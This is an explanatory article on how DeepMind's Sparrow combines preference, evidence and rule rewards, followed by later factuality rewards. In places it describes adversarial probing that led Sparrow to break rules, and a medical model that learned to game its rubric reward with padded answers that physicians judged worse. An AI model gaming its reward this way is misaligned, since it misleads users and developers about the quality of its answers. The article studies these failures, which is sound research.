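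Participants who targeted a specific rule were more likely to make Sparrow break it than those given a general instruction. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which people with the general instruction seldom thought to try even though it was on their list. Financial advice counts as a harm rule in the experiment but appears under correctness in the appendix. *STAR* (2024) later built on the same idea by generating detailed instructions that direct human testers to probe chosen risks.

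Raters also agreed more about the specific rules (0.53) than about the general one (0.37), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would give. Neither figure is high, but the difference matters because a classifier trained on these judgements learns less when raters contradict each other.

The classifiers showed a similar gap. The researchers compared them by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a classifier gives a higher violation score to a random dialogue that breaks a rule than to a random one that doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. The classifier trained on specific rules reached 0.85, so it would put about 15 in 100 such pairs in the wrong order. The one trained on the general rule reached 0.77, so it would get about 23 wrong.

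A developer could still use the general rule to find missing rules, because about 3 per cent of the dialogues that targeted it turned up harms that no specific rule covered.

This experiment is sometimes the best available evidence for breaking a judgement into parts, but it tested only harm rules, so it supports separating helpfulness from correctness only by analogy. Glaese and colleagues focused on harm because harmful language is varied and individually rare, which makes targeted probing valuable. The analogy is weak in one respect, because factual errors are not rare in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that anyone looking for a wrong answer from Sparrow could easily find one.

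Larger models may also need less detailed rules. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) replaced human judges of harm with a language model that compared replies according to written principles. They trained one preference model of 175 billion parameters on principles against five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power, and another on roughly the single principle "do what's best for humanity". The general model was only slightly worse at discouraging the traits, and it detected ordinary harmfulness better than a preference model trained on human feedback. Only the larger models did well with the general principle, and Kundu and colleagues conclude that specific principles still give finer control. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also explains that a model told to do what is good for humanity interprets that instruction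 based on its training data, and its developers may not notice a bias in the interpretation before release.

An argument in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies to correctness more directly. Suppose a judge compares two replies on several criteria but gives one overall verdict. The overall gap between the replies is then

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \alpha_m \Delta_m + Z_m$$

where $\Delta_m$ is the gap on the criterion of interest, $\alpha_m$ is the weight the judge implicitly gives it, and $Z_m$ is the combined effect of everything else. Let the criterion be correctness, with a weight of 0.2. If one reply is better on correctness by 1 point, and the other criteria together favour its rival by 0.3, the overall gap is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and the less correct reply tends to win. The reward model sees only the verdict, so it cannot tell that correctness pointed the other way. A separate question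 about correctness would have recorded the full gap. This is algebra rather than an experiment, and it assumes that the judge can assess correctness in isolation, which the crowdworkers in Hosking's study often could not.

Scoring each part of a judgement separately can teach a model to meet the listed criteria without giving better answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model on a reward of this kind, then graded its answers against criteria from physicians. The model's score fell from 54.1 to 26.0, even though a measure of coverage rose by 5.5 points. Training on a single holistic score lowered it less, to 36.7. Most of Sparrow's rules are prohibitions, which a model cannot satisfy by padding its answers, but it can satisfy many of them by declining to answer.

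## How are per-turn preferences, evidence judgements and rules combined into one reward?

Reinforcement learning maximizes a single reward, so Glaese and colleagues had to combine the judgements they had collected separately. First they trained a preference reward model on the raters' choices and their judgements about evidence. Then they added its score to the scores for the rules. The evidence judgements therefore affect the final reward only through what the preference model learned from them.

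### Rating one turn

Suppose a user asks Sparrow for Earth's radius. In the most common version of the task, the rater sees four candidate replies. Sparrow wrote two of them directly. For the other two, it first wrote a search query, ran it on Google, and then answered with a passage from the results in its context. The rater sees that passage, which is up to 500 characters long, beside the reply.

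Before the candidates appear, the rater says whether the question calls for a search. The rater then judges whether each candidate reply is plausible. If a candidate comes with evidence, the rater also judges whether the passage supports the reply. If it doesn't, the rater says whether facts quoted from the internet could support it. Finally, the rater picks the best of the four candidates.

Suppose, in the first section's example, that replies A (the right figure) and C (the diameter) came with a passage, while B (the vague answer) and D (Jupiter) did not. A careful rater judges A and C as before, finding support only for A. B and D have no passage to check, so the rater judges whether quotations could support them, and says they could for both. The rater then picks A. This one choice gives the developers information about the reply, the query behind it and whether Sparrow should have shown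 evidence.

The choices are noisy. When raters later compared replies from three models, they agreed on the best reply 67 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Training on many comparisons partly compensates for this noise. Glaese and colleagues used 49,861 comparisons collected for Sparrow, 32,405 of them with four options, and another 23,412 from an earlier project.

### Where the evidence questions came from

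That project was GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answers a single question and supports the answer with a word-for-word quotation. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters about plausibility and support in nearly the same terms later used for Sparrow. If a rater knew that an answer was false, it counted as unsupported regardless of the quotation.

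GopherCite also told its raters to prefer an answer that passed both checks over one that didn't. Otherwise they could decide for themselves, with some advice to favour helpful, fluent answers that took less reading. Their preferences therefore partly reflect judgements about the evidence. Sparrow's own raters picked whichever reply they thought best, but nearly a third of Sparrow's comparisons came from GopherCite, so its preference model also learned to give some priority to answers that passed the checks.

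Menick and colleagues also added checked facts directly to the preference data. They took claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset of statements that people had labelled as supported or refuted, and turned them into questions with two opposing answers. The FEVER label determined which answer was preferred. These comparisons made up 5,817 of GopherCite's 33,242. The researchers rated 50 of them by hand and agreed with the automatic label 87 per cent of the time.

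The labels still measure support rather than truth. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters judged 59.3 per cent of GopherCite's answers to be both supported and plausible. Only 22.2 per cent were truthful and informative, against 21.2 per cent for the underlying model without this training. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that the format encourages such answers. Few web pages deny that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so there is little to quote in support of a true answer.

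### The preference model's loss

Sparrow's preference model gives each candidate a score and predicts the rater's choice with the Bradley-Terry formula, extended from two replies to several. The developers first split each comparison into smaller ones. A rater who picked A from the four replies about Earth produces three of these: A against B, A against C, and A against D. To each pair the developers added a distractor, a reply drawn at random from unrelated conversations. The loss, the quantity that training lowers, is

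$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pr}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} \;-\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{r_b}}{\sum_i e^{r_i}}\right] \;+\; \lambda\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)^2$$

where $r_i$ is the score of reply $i$, $r_b$ is the score of the reply the rater chose, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are constants that the developers set. The Sparrow paper prints the middle term without its minus sign, which must be a slip, since lowering the term in that form would push the chosen reply's score down. The usual two-reply version, as given by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, has the minus sign.

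The middle term is the choice loss. If the model scores A at 1.2, C at 0.4 and the distractor at −1.5, it gives A a 66 per cent chance of being the rater's choice, and the loss is 0.42. If the distractor also scores 0.4, A's chance drops to 53 per cent and the loss rises to 0.64. Including distractors therefore trains the model to give low scores to replies unrelated to the question, however well written they are.

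The first term uses the evidence labels. A second output of the same network estimates the probability that a reply with evidence is both supported and plausible, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's verdict. If it gives A a probability of 0.8 and the rater marked A as supported and plausible, the loss is 0.22. If it also gives 0.8 to C, which the rater marked as unsupported, the loss is 1.61. GopherCite's developers weighted the two losses equally ($\alpha = 0.5$).

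The last term is a regulariser that keeps the scores centred on zero. The choice loss cannot do this because it uses only the differences between scores. In the example above, the three scores add up to 0.1, and the square of that sum is 0.01. Adding 100 to each score would raise the square to about 90,000.

The fixed zero matters because raters could also mark every reply as bad. In that case the loss treats an imaginary extra option, with a score fixed at zero, as the rater's choice. Suppose two rejected replies have scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The model then gives the imaginary option only a 17 per cent chance of being chosen, and the loss is 1.76. With scores of −1 and −1.5, the loss would be 0.46. Training pushes the scores of rejected replies below zero, the level of an average reply. In some collections raters could also declare a tie, and the loss was then lowest when the tied replies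 had equal scores.

Comparisons show which reply is better but not whether any reply is good, and the "all bad" option partly fixes this. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, build a reward model around the same idea. Every comparison includes the option to reject all the replies, with a fixed score of zero. A reply that a rater accepts must therefore score above zero as well as above the other replies, whereas Sparrow adds its imaginary option only when the rater rejects every reply. In Rho and Lee's model, a positive score means that people would accept the reply more often than they would reject it.

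Rho and Lee tested this by having a system write film reviews with a given sentiment. With an ordinary reward model, the number of unacceptable texts it returned more than doubled when it chose from 32 candidates instead of 1. Withholding replies that scored below a threshold cut those failures by 70 per cent. Sparrow's developers trained the zero point into their scores but did not use it to withhold replies, so Sparrow shows its highest-scoring reply even if every candidate is poor.

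### How evidence labels affect the score

Sparrow's reward uses the preference model's preference score, but does not directly use its prediction of whether the evidence supports a claim. The main text of the Sparrow paper mentions "evidence-specific rewards", but the reward formula in its appendix has no such term. The support labels used in training can still affect the preference score, because both outputs are computed from the same internal features. To predict support, the network has to represent whether a passage backs a claim, and the preference output can then use that information.

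Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that this works. They trained a small reward model based on Gemma 2B, with one output for preferences and others for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They used it to train a policy and to pick the best of many replies, on prompts unlike those in its training data. The preference output alone did about as well as an average of all the outputs, and clearly better than a preference model trained without the attributes. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models worked less well. When picking the best of many replies, this average did worse than the preference model alone, because the attribute model was weak.

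They also prove a guarantee. Under certain conditions,

$$r_m \ge c\,r_s - \varepsilon$$

where $r_s$ is the preference score, $r_m$ is the average of the attribute scores, and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. A high preference score then ensures a respectable average on the attributes. This is less reassuring for correctness than it sounds. The proof assumes that the attributes rise with preference on the whole, and a persuasive error is a case where they part. It also protects only the average, so a reply could be weak on correctness and make up for it on everything else. And the researchers measured success with a larger preference model, which may share the blind spots of the first.

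Sparrow's developers therefore had no setting for how much evidence should count in the reward. They could raise $\alpha$ and retrain to make the network more sensitive to support, but the preference output would still fit the raters' choices, so an unsupported reply that raters liked would still score well. Using the predicted probability of support as a third reward would have given the developers that control, but they would have had to set another weight.

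### The reward for reinforcement learning

With the preference model and the rule reward model trained, Glaese and colleagues scored each reply that Sparrow wrote during reinforcement learning as follows:

$$R_{\text{agent}} = \tilde{R}_{\text{pr}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde{R}_{\text{rule}_i} - \big(\kappa T + \gamma\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{invalid}}\big)$$

$R_{\text{pr}}$ is the preference score, and $R_{\text{rule}_i}$ is the score for rule $i$ out of $n$, which is higher when the reply seems to follow the rule. A tilde means the score has been normalised by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation, which makes scores on different scales comparable. $T$ is the number of tokens in the reply, and the last symbol equals 1 if the reply is badly formatted and 0 otherwise. The constant $\kappa$ is small and discourages rambling, while $\gamma$ is large.

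As an invented example, suppose a reply has a preference score of 1.4, and recent scores have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Its normalised preference is (1.4 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 1.5. If its normalised rule scores average 0.3, it has 60 tokens and $\kappa$ is 0.002, the reward is 1.5 + 0.3 − (0.002 × 60) = 1.68. If $\gamma$ is 10, the same reply with broken formatting would score 1.68 − 10 = −8.32. The KL penalty enters the training loss separately, with a weight of 0.2.

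This formula covers only Sparrow's own replies. During training Sparrow also plays the user and writes search queries, which lets it practise on conversations with itself. Glaese and colleagues used two preference models for this, one trained on all the comparisons and the other only on statements without evidence. They found that having two worked better, though they hoped that more data would let them train a single one. Different turns get different scores:

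| Turn that Sparrow writes | Preference model trained on all comparisons | Preference model trained without evidence | Rule reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent (its reply to the user) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search Query | Yes | No | No |
| User | No | Yes | No |

A search query is hard to score because its value depends on what the search returns. To prepare the preference model for this, Glaese and colleagues made copies of the comparisons that were cut off after the query or after the search result, and kept the rater's final choice as the label. The model therefore learned to predict from the query alone whether raters would prefer the eventual reply. During reinforcement learning, the query's only reward is this prediction, which Glaese and colleagues call rewarding it "myopically". If a promising query leads to a bad answer, the answer gets a low reward, but the query's reward stays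 high.

During reinforcement learning, Sparrow decides at random whether to search, so it does not learn when to search either. In use, it can write replies with and without search evidence and use the reward models to choose among them, so the preference score also largely determines whether the chosen reply uses evidence.

The formula gives preference as much weight as all 23 rules combined, so each rule has 1/23 of the weight of preference. Normalisation partly makes up for this when violations are rare, because a rare event lies many standard deviations from the mean. Suppose a rule's score takes only two values, depending on whether the reply follows the rule or breaks it. If Sparrow breaks the rule in 1 reply in 100, the two values are about 10 standard deviations apart, and dividing by 23 shows that a violation lowers the reward by about 0.44. If Sparrow breaks the rule in 1 reply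 in 10, the gap is only 3.3 standard deviations and a violation lowers the reward by 0.14, which a reply can easily make up for if raters like it slightly more.

The penalty for one violation may be larger, because the main text can be read as averaging the rule scores and then normalising the result, while the appendix normalises each score before averaging. An average of many scores varies less than each score does, so normalising after averaging would make one violation lower the reward more. If violations of the 23 rules were equally common and unrelated, the penalty in the 1-in-10 case would be about 0.7.

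### Reranking, and how a violation gets lost

Sparrow also uses its reward models after training. Before answering, it drafts eight replies: four directly, and four from two search queries with two results each. It then shows the user the reply with the highest value of

$$R_{\text{rerank}} = \frac{e^{R_{\text{pr}}}}{e^{R_{\text{pr}}}+e^{\text{AVG}(R_{\text{pr}})}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule}_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

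This step, called reranking, multiplies two factors. The first is the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater would prefer the reply to one with an average score. The second is the geometric mean of the rule scores, where each score is the estimated probability that the reply follows the rule. Unlike in a sum, a rule score of zero makes the whole product zero, however much raters would like the reply. When the list of rules is long, the exponent $1/n$ in the geometric mean makes a single low score above zero matter much less.

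Suppose a user with a sprained ankle asks for help. One draft, the advice, gives treatment instructions. It has a preference score of 1, but the rule reward model gives it only a 0.3 probability of following the rule on medical advice. The other draft, the referral, suggests seeing a doctor and has a preference score of 0.2. All the other rule scores are 0.9 for both drafts, the referral also scores 0.9 on medical advice, and the average preference score is 0. The first factor is then 0.731 for the advice and 0.550 for the referral. Which draft wins depends on how many other rules there are:

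| Number of rules | Geometric mean for the advice | Final score, advice | Final score, referral | Sparrow shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.624 | 0.456 | 0.495 | The referral |
| 4 | 0.684 | 0.500 | 0.495 | The advice |
| 23 | 0.858 | 0.627 | 0.495 | The advice |

The medical advice is the same in every row. The developers have only added rules, about insults, repetition and so on, that both drafts follow equally well. The bad score is a third of the good one, and the formula takes the $n$th root of that ratio, so the violation lowers the advice's score by 31 per cent with 3 rules but by less than 5 per cent with 23. Even if the rule reward model gave the advice only a 1 per cent probability of complying with the rule, the advice would still score higher with 23 rules, by 0.541 to 0.495. That probability would have to fall to about 0.0013 before the referral scored higher.

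Developers still have good reason to use the exponent, because it stops a long list of rules from outweighing everything else in the reward. Without it, a reply with 0.9 on all 23 rules would have a product of 0.089, and one with 0.92 on all of them would have 0.147. The 0.02 difference per rule is probably classifier noise, yet it would raise the score by two thirds, which is more than the gap in preference between the two drafts.

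Taking the lowest rule score instead of the average would avoid both problems. The advice would then score 0.731 × 0.3 = 0.219 and lose clearly, whatever the number of rules. Glaese and colleagues used this approach when they tested whether their classifier could tell that a dialogue broke any rule, taking the highest violation probability across the rules. However, one false alarm can give a good reply a low score. Dilution may have contributed to Sparrow's persistent trouble with medical advice, alongside the causes mentioned earlier.

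### Keeping one bad score visible

Later work suggests that dilution matters in practice, and that the number of scores affects how much. *FACES* (2026), a study of emotional support conversations, rates replies on five dimensions. It selected the top quarter of 1,829 candidate replies under several formulas. With a plain average, 2.4 per cent of the selected replies (about 11 of 457) were critical failures, compared with none under the geometric mean. This fits the arithmetic above, because a low score is diluted far less among five scores than among 23. One score of 0.1 among scores of 0.9 pulls the geometric mean down to 0.58 when there are five scores, but only to 0.82 when there are 23.

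Selecting from existing replies is a mild test, since no model has yet learned to exploit the formula. The medical model described earlier, from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, did learn to exploit its reward, which was a weighted sum of many criteria. Before training, the researchers tested that reward by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Deleting the key recommendation lowered an answer's score by 0.9 points, while mentioning an extra checklist item without any analysis raised it by 7.3. After training, when a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

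The researchers then kept the wording of the criteria but changed how the reward combined them. They sorted the criteria into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 34.9, recovering about a third of the drop. Reweighting the criteria recovered none of the drop (25.3), and making answers 42 per cent shorter recovered almost none (27.1). The reweighting result is discouraging for developers who hope to protect correctness by giving it a larger weight in a sum.

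Other researchers have changed the formula so that a very low score matters more. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) sets a threshold at which each reward is good enough, and argues that gains beyond it should count for less. With a plain sum, training can keep improving qualities that are already adequate while a critical one stays low. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) treats some criteria, including factual consistency, as a bottom line. It takes a smoothed geometric mean of these criteria and a weighted average of the rest, such as style and usefulness. Improvements in the second group count only when the bottom-line scores are high enough. Because the geometric mean covers only a few criteria, there are few other scores in it that could offset a factual error.

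## What did the combined reward change in Sparrow's answers?

Raters preferred Sparrow's answers to those of the prompted Chinchilla baseline, found it harder to make Sparrow break its rules, and usually judged its evidence convincing. Sparrow's factual claims were also true more often. Some of this improvement may not come from the combined reward, because Sparrow could search the web and had learned to imitate well-rated replies before reinforcement learning began.

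### Preference and rule-breaking

To measure helpfulness, Glaese and colleagues started dialogues from 200 opening turns. Half came from ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and half came from conversations in which people had asked Sparrow factual questions. Raters chose among three replies: one from the model under test, one from a baseline that never searched, and one from a baseline that always searched. With only two replies, one with a passage from a search and one without, raters might have gotten into the habit of picking the same kind without reading closely.

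If all three replies were equally good, the model under test would win about a third of the time, so a preference rate of 40 per cent would be a good result. Raters agreed only moderately about which reply was best (0.44, on the same scale as their agreement about rules). Random disagreement pulls every model's preference rate towards a third, so it is more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one. Tastes that raters share, such as a liking for confident answers, could still skew the rates.

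In the probing test, participants tried to make Sparrow break an assigned rule and succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. According to DeepMind, the original dialogue model broke rules roughly three times as often. The test used 18 rules on harm and misinformation and left out the four helpfulness rules. The 8 per cent figure combines results for rules as different as those on threats and financial advice, and Sparrow improved much less on some rules than on others. Because participants were trying to cause violations, the figure doesn't estimate how often Sparrow breaks rules in ordinary use. It also doesn't measure accuracy, which the rules barely cover.

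A model trained only by imitation also broke fewer rules than the baseline. It learned to reproduce replies that raters had preferred, along with its own side of well-rated probing dialogues in which it had broken no rule. Some of the benefit therefore came from the ratings themselves, without any reward model. Reranking, which picks the best of several drafts, raised preference rates for the baseline, the imitation-trained model and the model trained by reinforcement learning. Sparrow, which used both reinforcement learning and reranking, did best on the two tests taken together.

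### What happened when preference was the only reward

A separate experiment comes closer to isolating the rewards. Glaese and colleagues trained several versions of Chinchilla by reinforcement learning, with evidence and reranking switched off. They varied the reward (preference alone or preference plus rules) and whether the training dialogues included adversarial ones.

Training on preference alone made raters prefer the model to the baseline much more often, but it also made the model break more rules. The sprained ankle example from the previous section suggests why. Raters may well prefer treatment instructions to a recommendation to see a doctor, and if preference is the only reward, training favours the instructions. More generally, a model that engages with every question will please most users, but it will also break rules when a malicious user leads it to.

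Adding the rule reward and adding adversarial dialogues each lowered the violation rate. Doing both lowered it the most, and raters still preferred the resulting model to the baseline by a wide margin.

The adversarial dialogues matter because a reward can only discourage replies that the model produces in training. They came from people trying to make the model break the rules and from Chinchilla, which the researchers prompted to write hostile questions. As an invented example, suppose that ordinary questions lead to a violation in 1 reply in 1,000, and adversarial ones in 1 reply in 10. Training on 10,000 ordinary questions would then produce about 10 violations to penalise. If 2,000 of those questions were adversarial, there would be about 208. Adversarial dialogues presumably help even without a rule reward, because raters dislike many violations and the preference model therefore gives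 replies such as insults low scores.

This experiment is the best evidence from Sparrow that one preference score is not enough, but the evidence is about rules, and mostly about harm. Search was switched off, so there were no passages to check replies against, and the experiment could not test whether rewarding well-supported answers makes a model more truthful.

The rule reward model also couldn't detect harmful biases that show up only across many dialogues, because it scores one dialogue at a time. In tests, Glaese and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made the model use stereotypes more often. The increase was largest on questions that were ambiguous about which person was meant.

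### How often the evidence supported the answer

When Sparrow answered factual questions with evidence, raters found 78 per cent of its answers both supported and plausible. The table gives the rates for all seven versions that Glaese and colleagues tested. They counted only turns where raters thought the reply needed outside information. The last column is the product of the two before it, which gives the share of these turns where the user got a supported and plausible answer with evidence.

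| Model | Showed evidence | Supported and plausible, when it showed evidence | Supported and plausible, out of all such turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained, chooses whether to search | 84% | 57% | 48% |
| Baseline, always searches | 100% | 61% | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 2 drafts | 87% | 68% | 59% |
| Baseline, chooses whether to search | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Baseline, best of 8 drafts | 88% | 71% | 62% |
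| Imitation-trained, best of 8 drafts | 91% | 76% | 69% |
| Sparrow (reinforcement learning, best of 8 drafts) | 84% | 78% | 66% |

DeepMind's summary presents the 78 per cent as the rate for factual questions in general, but that figure excludes the 16 per cent of turns where Sparrow showed no evidence. Counting those turns as failures lowers the rate to 66 per cent, slightly below that of the imitation-trained model with eight drafts. This slightly understates Sparrow's performance, because some of its replies without evidence were proper refusals. But a model can raise the reported rate by showing evidence only when the evidence is good, much as LaMDA could raise its groundedness by making fewer claims.

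Choosing among eight drafts, or reranking, seems to have raised the support rate more than reinforcement learning did. It raised the imitation-trained model's rate from 57 to 76 per cent, and that of the model trained by reinforcement learning from 68 to 78 per cent. The baseline's rate hardly changed, but the baseline showed evidence on 88 per cent of turns instead of 70. Reranking uses the same reward models as training, so the gain still comes from the combined scores, but a developer could have got most of it without reinforcement learning.

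The differences at the bottom of the table are also small given the number of answers rated. The Sparrow paper describes its margins of error as 90 per cent intervals, but the margins printed with these rates are only about 60 per cent as wide as the paper's formula gives. The intervals recalculated from the sample sizes are about 73 to 83 per cent for Sparrow and 67 to 75 per cent for the baseline with eight drafts. Sparrow is probably better than that baseline, but its lead over the imitation-trained model with eight drafts could easily be due to chance.

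The preference model had learned to predict these same verdicts about support, which is another reason for caution. Choosing the highest-scoring draft selects for good evidence, but also for anything else that persuades raters the evidence is good.

Across 631 turns, raters and Sparrow agreed more than 90 per cent of the time on whether a reply needed evidence. Glaese and colleagues consider this a strong result because they had trained Sparrow only on raters' choices between replies. But the test was fairly easy, because they had added 100 conversational questions for which few people would expect a source. In 7 per cent of cases, raters wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none. In about half of these, the raters changed their minds once they saw the reply. In most of the rest, Sparrow had rightly declined to answer, its search had found nothing good, or the raters had made a mistake.

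### Sparrow against GopherCite

Glaese and colleagues compared Sparrow with GopherCite, which had four times as many parameters, on 121 of GopherCite's test questions. The version of Sparrow they used chose its answer from four drafts, all with evidence, while GopherCite chose from 16. Raters found 54 per cent of Sparrow's answers supported and plausible, against 59 per cent of GopherCite's, each with a margin of error of about 7 points. Yet they preferred Sparrow's answer 63 per cent of the time.

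Raters liked Sparrow's answers better even though the evidence for them was no stronger and may have been weaker. A developer who measured only preference would have seen a clear improvement and missed that the evidence had not improved.

These percentages also depend on the test. Sparrow's rate was 78 per cent on its own questions but 54 per cent in this comparison, where every question called for an explanation and Sparrow had to give evidence each time. Menick and colleagues had earlier measured GopherCite at 66.9 per cent on the same set of questions, also with 16 drafts, 8 points higher than its rate here. The samples are small, so the gap may be chance, but it is as large as Sparrow's lead over the baseline with eight drafts.

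### Checking the answers against the facts

None of these tests measured whether the answers were true. To measure this, Glaese and colleagues collected 200 conversations in which people asked factual questions and follow-ups, half with Sparrow and half with the baseline that never searched. The participants were not told to provoke violations. Some of the researchers then looked up the claims in each reply and rated the reply on a five-point scale from false to true, ignoring any passage Sparrow had shown, which they rated separately. The participants also said how trustworthy they had found the model.

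| | Baseline without search | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Replies true or mostly true | 63% | 82% |
| Replies true | 44% | 63% |
| Participants who found the model trustworthy or very trustworthy | 54% | 69% |
| Participants who found it very trustworthy | 23% | 34% |

The share of replies that were false or mostly false fell by about half, from 37 to 18 per cent. This matters more than the rise in supported answers, because the researchers checked the replies against outside sources instead of relying on the evidence Sparrow showed. The models that Wen and colleagues trained, by contrast, became more convincing but hardly more correct.

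The check was rough, and DeepMind published the conversations with a warning that the ratings are "cursory" and not reliable. The researchers knew what they hoped to find, and they would have been able to tell which model they were rating from the passages beside Sparrow's replies. They also left out replies they were unsure about, so doubtful answers did not count against Sparrow. One of these was its advice that eating cheese before bed is a good idea because cheese contains tryptophan.

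Some answers in the published conversations were true but poorly supported by their evidence, or true but unhelpful. Asked why the distance around the equator is greater than the distance around the poles, Sparrow correctly explained that Earth bulges at the equator, but the passage beside its answer was about measurements of the circumference, and the researchers marked it as mostly unsupportive. Another user asked for dishes to make with edamame. Sparrow replied that it was just a computer program and didn't know any recipes, then wrote "There are some recipes here:" and stopped. The researchers rated this reply as true, but they were not rating helpfulness. The reply hardly answered the question, although the passage beside it did list some dishes.

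Sparrow made a more worrying mistake in a conversation about synaesthesia, a condition in which the senses overlap. A user with the condition asked whether it was linked to IQ. Sparrow said that a research paper had found no link, but the passage it showed described a study suggesting that training people to have synaesthetic experiences could raise their IQ. The researchers rated the reply as mostly false but marked the passage as supportive, perhaps because their instructions asked whether it helped them check the answer. Although the passage that exposed the mistake was on the screen, the user apparently still believed the answer, replying "I am relieved to hear that" and rating Sparrow's trustworthiness as "very good" at the end.

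Even perfect ratings would not show how much of the improvement came from the reward, because the baseline in this check could not search, and looking things up can itself make more answers correct. Glaese and colleagues credit both the search results and the training for good evidence, but they did not fact-check a baseline that searched, which would have separated the two.

They also reported no test that isolates the effect of the raters' judgements about evidence. A direct test would be to train two preference models on the same comparisons, only one of them with the loss for supported and plausible answers, and then use each to train a policy with the same access to search. Fact-checking both policies' answers would show what the evidence labels add beyond the raters' choices.

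## How do newer systems reward factual claims, and what happens to helpfulness?

Sparrow's raters judged whether one short passage supported a whole reply, and their judgments affected the reward only through the preference model. Newer systems use a program to check each claim in a reply and include the result directly in the reward. In the developers' own tests, this raises factual precision (the share of a reply's checkable claims that the evidence supports), in one case by more than 20 percentage points. Helpfulness falls when precision is the only reward, and mostly recovers when developers add a second reward for helpfulness. But a reproduction study from October 2026 found much smaller gains and did not reproduce the helpfulness reported for one method.

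### Checking a reply claim by claim

Suppose a model answers the question about Earth's radius with "Earth's mean radius is about 6,371 kilometres. It is the third planet from the Sun and has two moons." A language model splits this answer into three claims, about the radius, the planet's position and the number of moons. The program searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence on each claim, and a language model decides whether the results support it. Here they would support two of the three claims, so factual precision is 67 per cent and the detail level, which is the number of supported claims, is 2.

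FActScore (2023) checks the claims in biographies against Wikipedia. VeriScore (2024) checks claims against Google search results and skips statements that can't be verified, so it suits a wider range of subjects. Both measures count a true claim against the reply, as they would a false one, if the search finds nothing about it.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues argued for rewarding parts of a reply. Ma, Shi and colleagues cite that paper in *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) as an example of rewards that capture finer distinctions in people's preferences. In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues used one reward for factual claims and another for following instructions.

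### FLAME and the trouble with better examples

Lin and colleagues began with a small experiment on biographies, using Llama 2 7B. They gave the model retrieved documents to write from, which raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. When they then trained the model to imitate these better biographies without the documents, it scored 35.7, lower than the 37.9 of a model trained on biographies it had written without documents.

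Lin and colleagues found that training on preferences could make a model's biographies more or less accurate, depending on how the pairs of replies were chosen. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate reward model. When the better reply came from the model with documents and the worse one from the model without, FActScore, a measure of factual accuracy, fell to 23.5, and the average biography contained about 35 wrong claims instead of 22. When both replies came from the model without documents and FActScore was used to decide which was better, the score rose to 41.6.

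Lin and colleagues suspect that the document-based biographies contained facts the model had not learned, so imitating them taught it to make claims beyond its knowledge. If so, more accurate examples are not enough to fix correctness, and the reward has to score what the model writes from its own knowledge.

For the full system, Lin and colleagues moved to Llama 2 70B and to instructions of every kind. A language model first classified each instruction as factual, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, or not, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon. The model ranked its own replies to every instruction by how well they followed it. For the factual instructions, Lin and colleagues added pairs of replies ranked by the share of correct claims, and discarded any of these pairs whose instruction-following scores were more than 0.5 apart. This keeps the factual pairs from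 training the model much toward or away from helpfulness.

FLAME scored 5.6 points higher for factual accuracy on biographies than the same model with standard training. On general instructions, a GPT-4 judge chose FLAME's replies over the standard model's 51.2 per cent of the time, so the extra accuracy did not seem to reduce helpfulness.

### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

FLAME's pairs stay fixed while the model being trained changes. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) wanted to score fresh replies throughout training with GRPO, which compares each reply with others to the same prompt. The main obstacle was speed, since VeriScore took about two minutes to check one reply. They cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, though the checking alone used 32 high-end graphics processors.

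Their reward for a well-formed reply $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$R(y \mid x) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y_{\text{ans}} \succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ the number that evidence supports. The last symbol equals 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The developers set the weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$. A badly formatted reply gets −1 whatever it contains.

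The three terms cover precision, detail and relevance. Three replies show how the first two behave:

| Supported claims | Plain precision, $F/T$ | First term, $F/(T+1)$ | $\log(1+F)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 20 of 25 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 3.04 |
| 45 of 50 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 3.83 |

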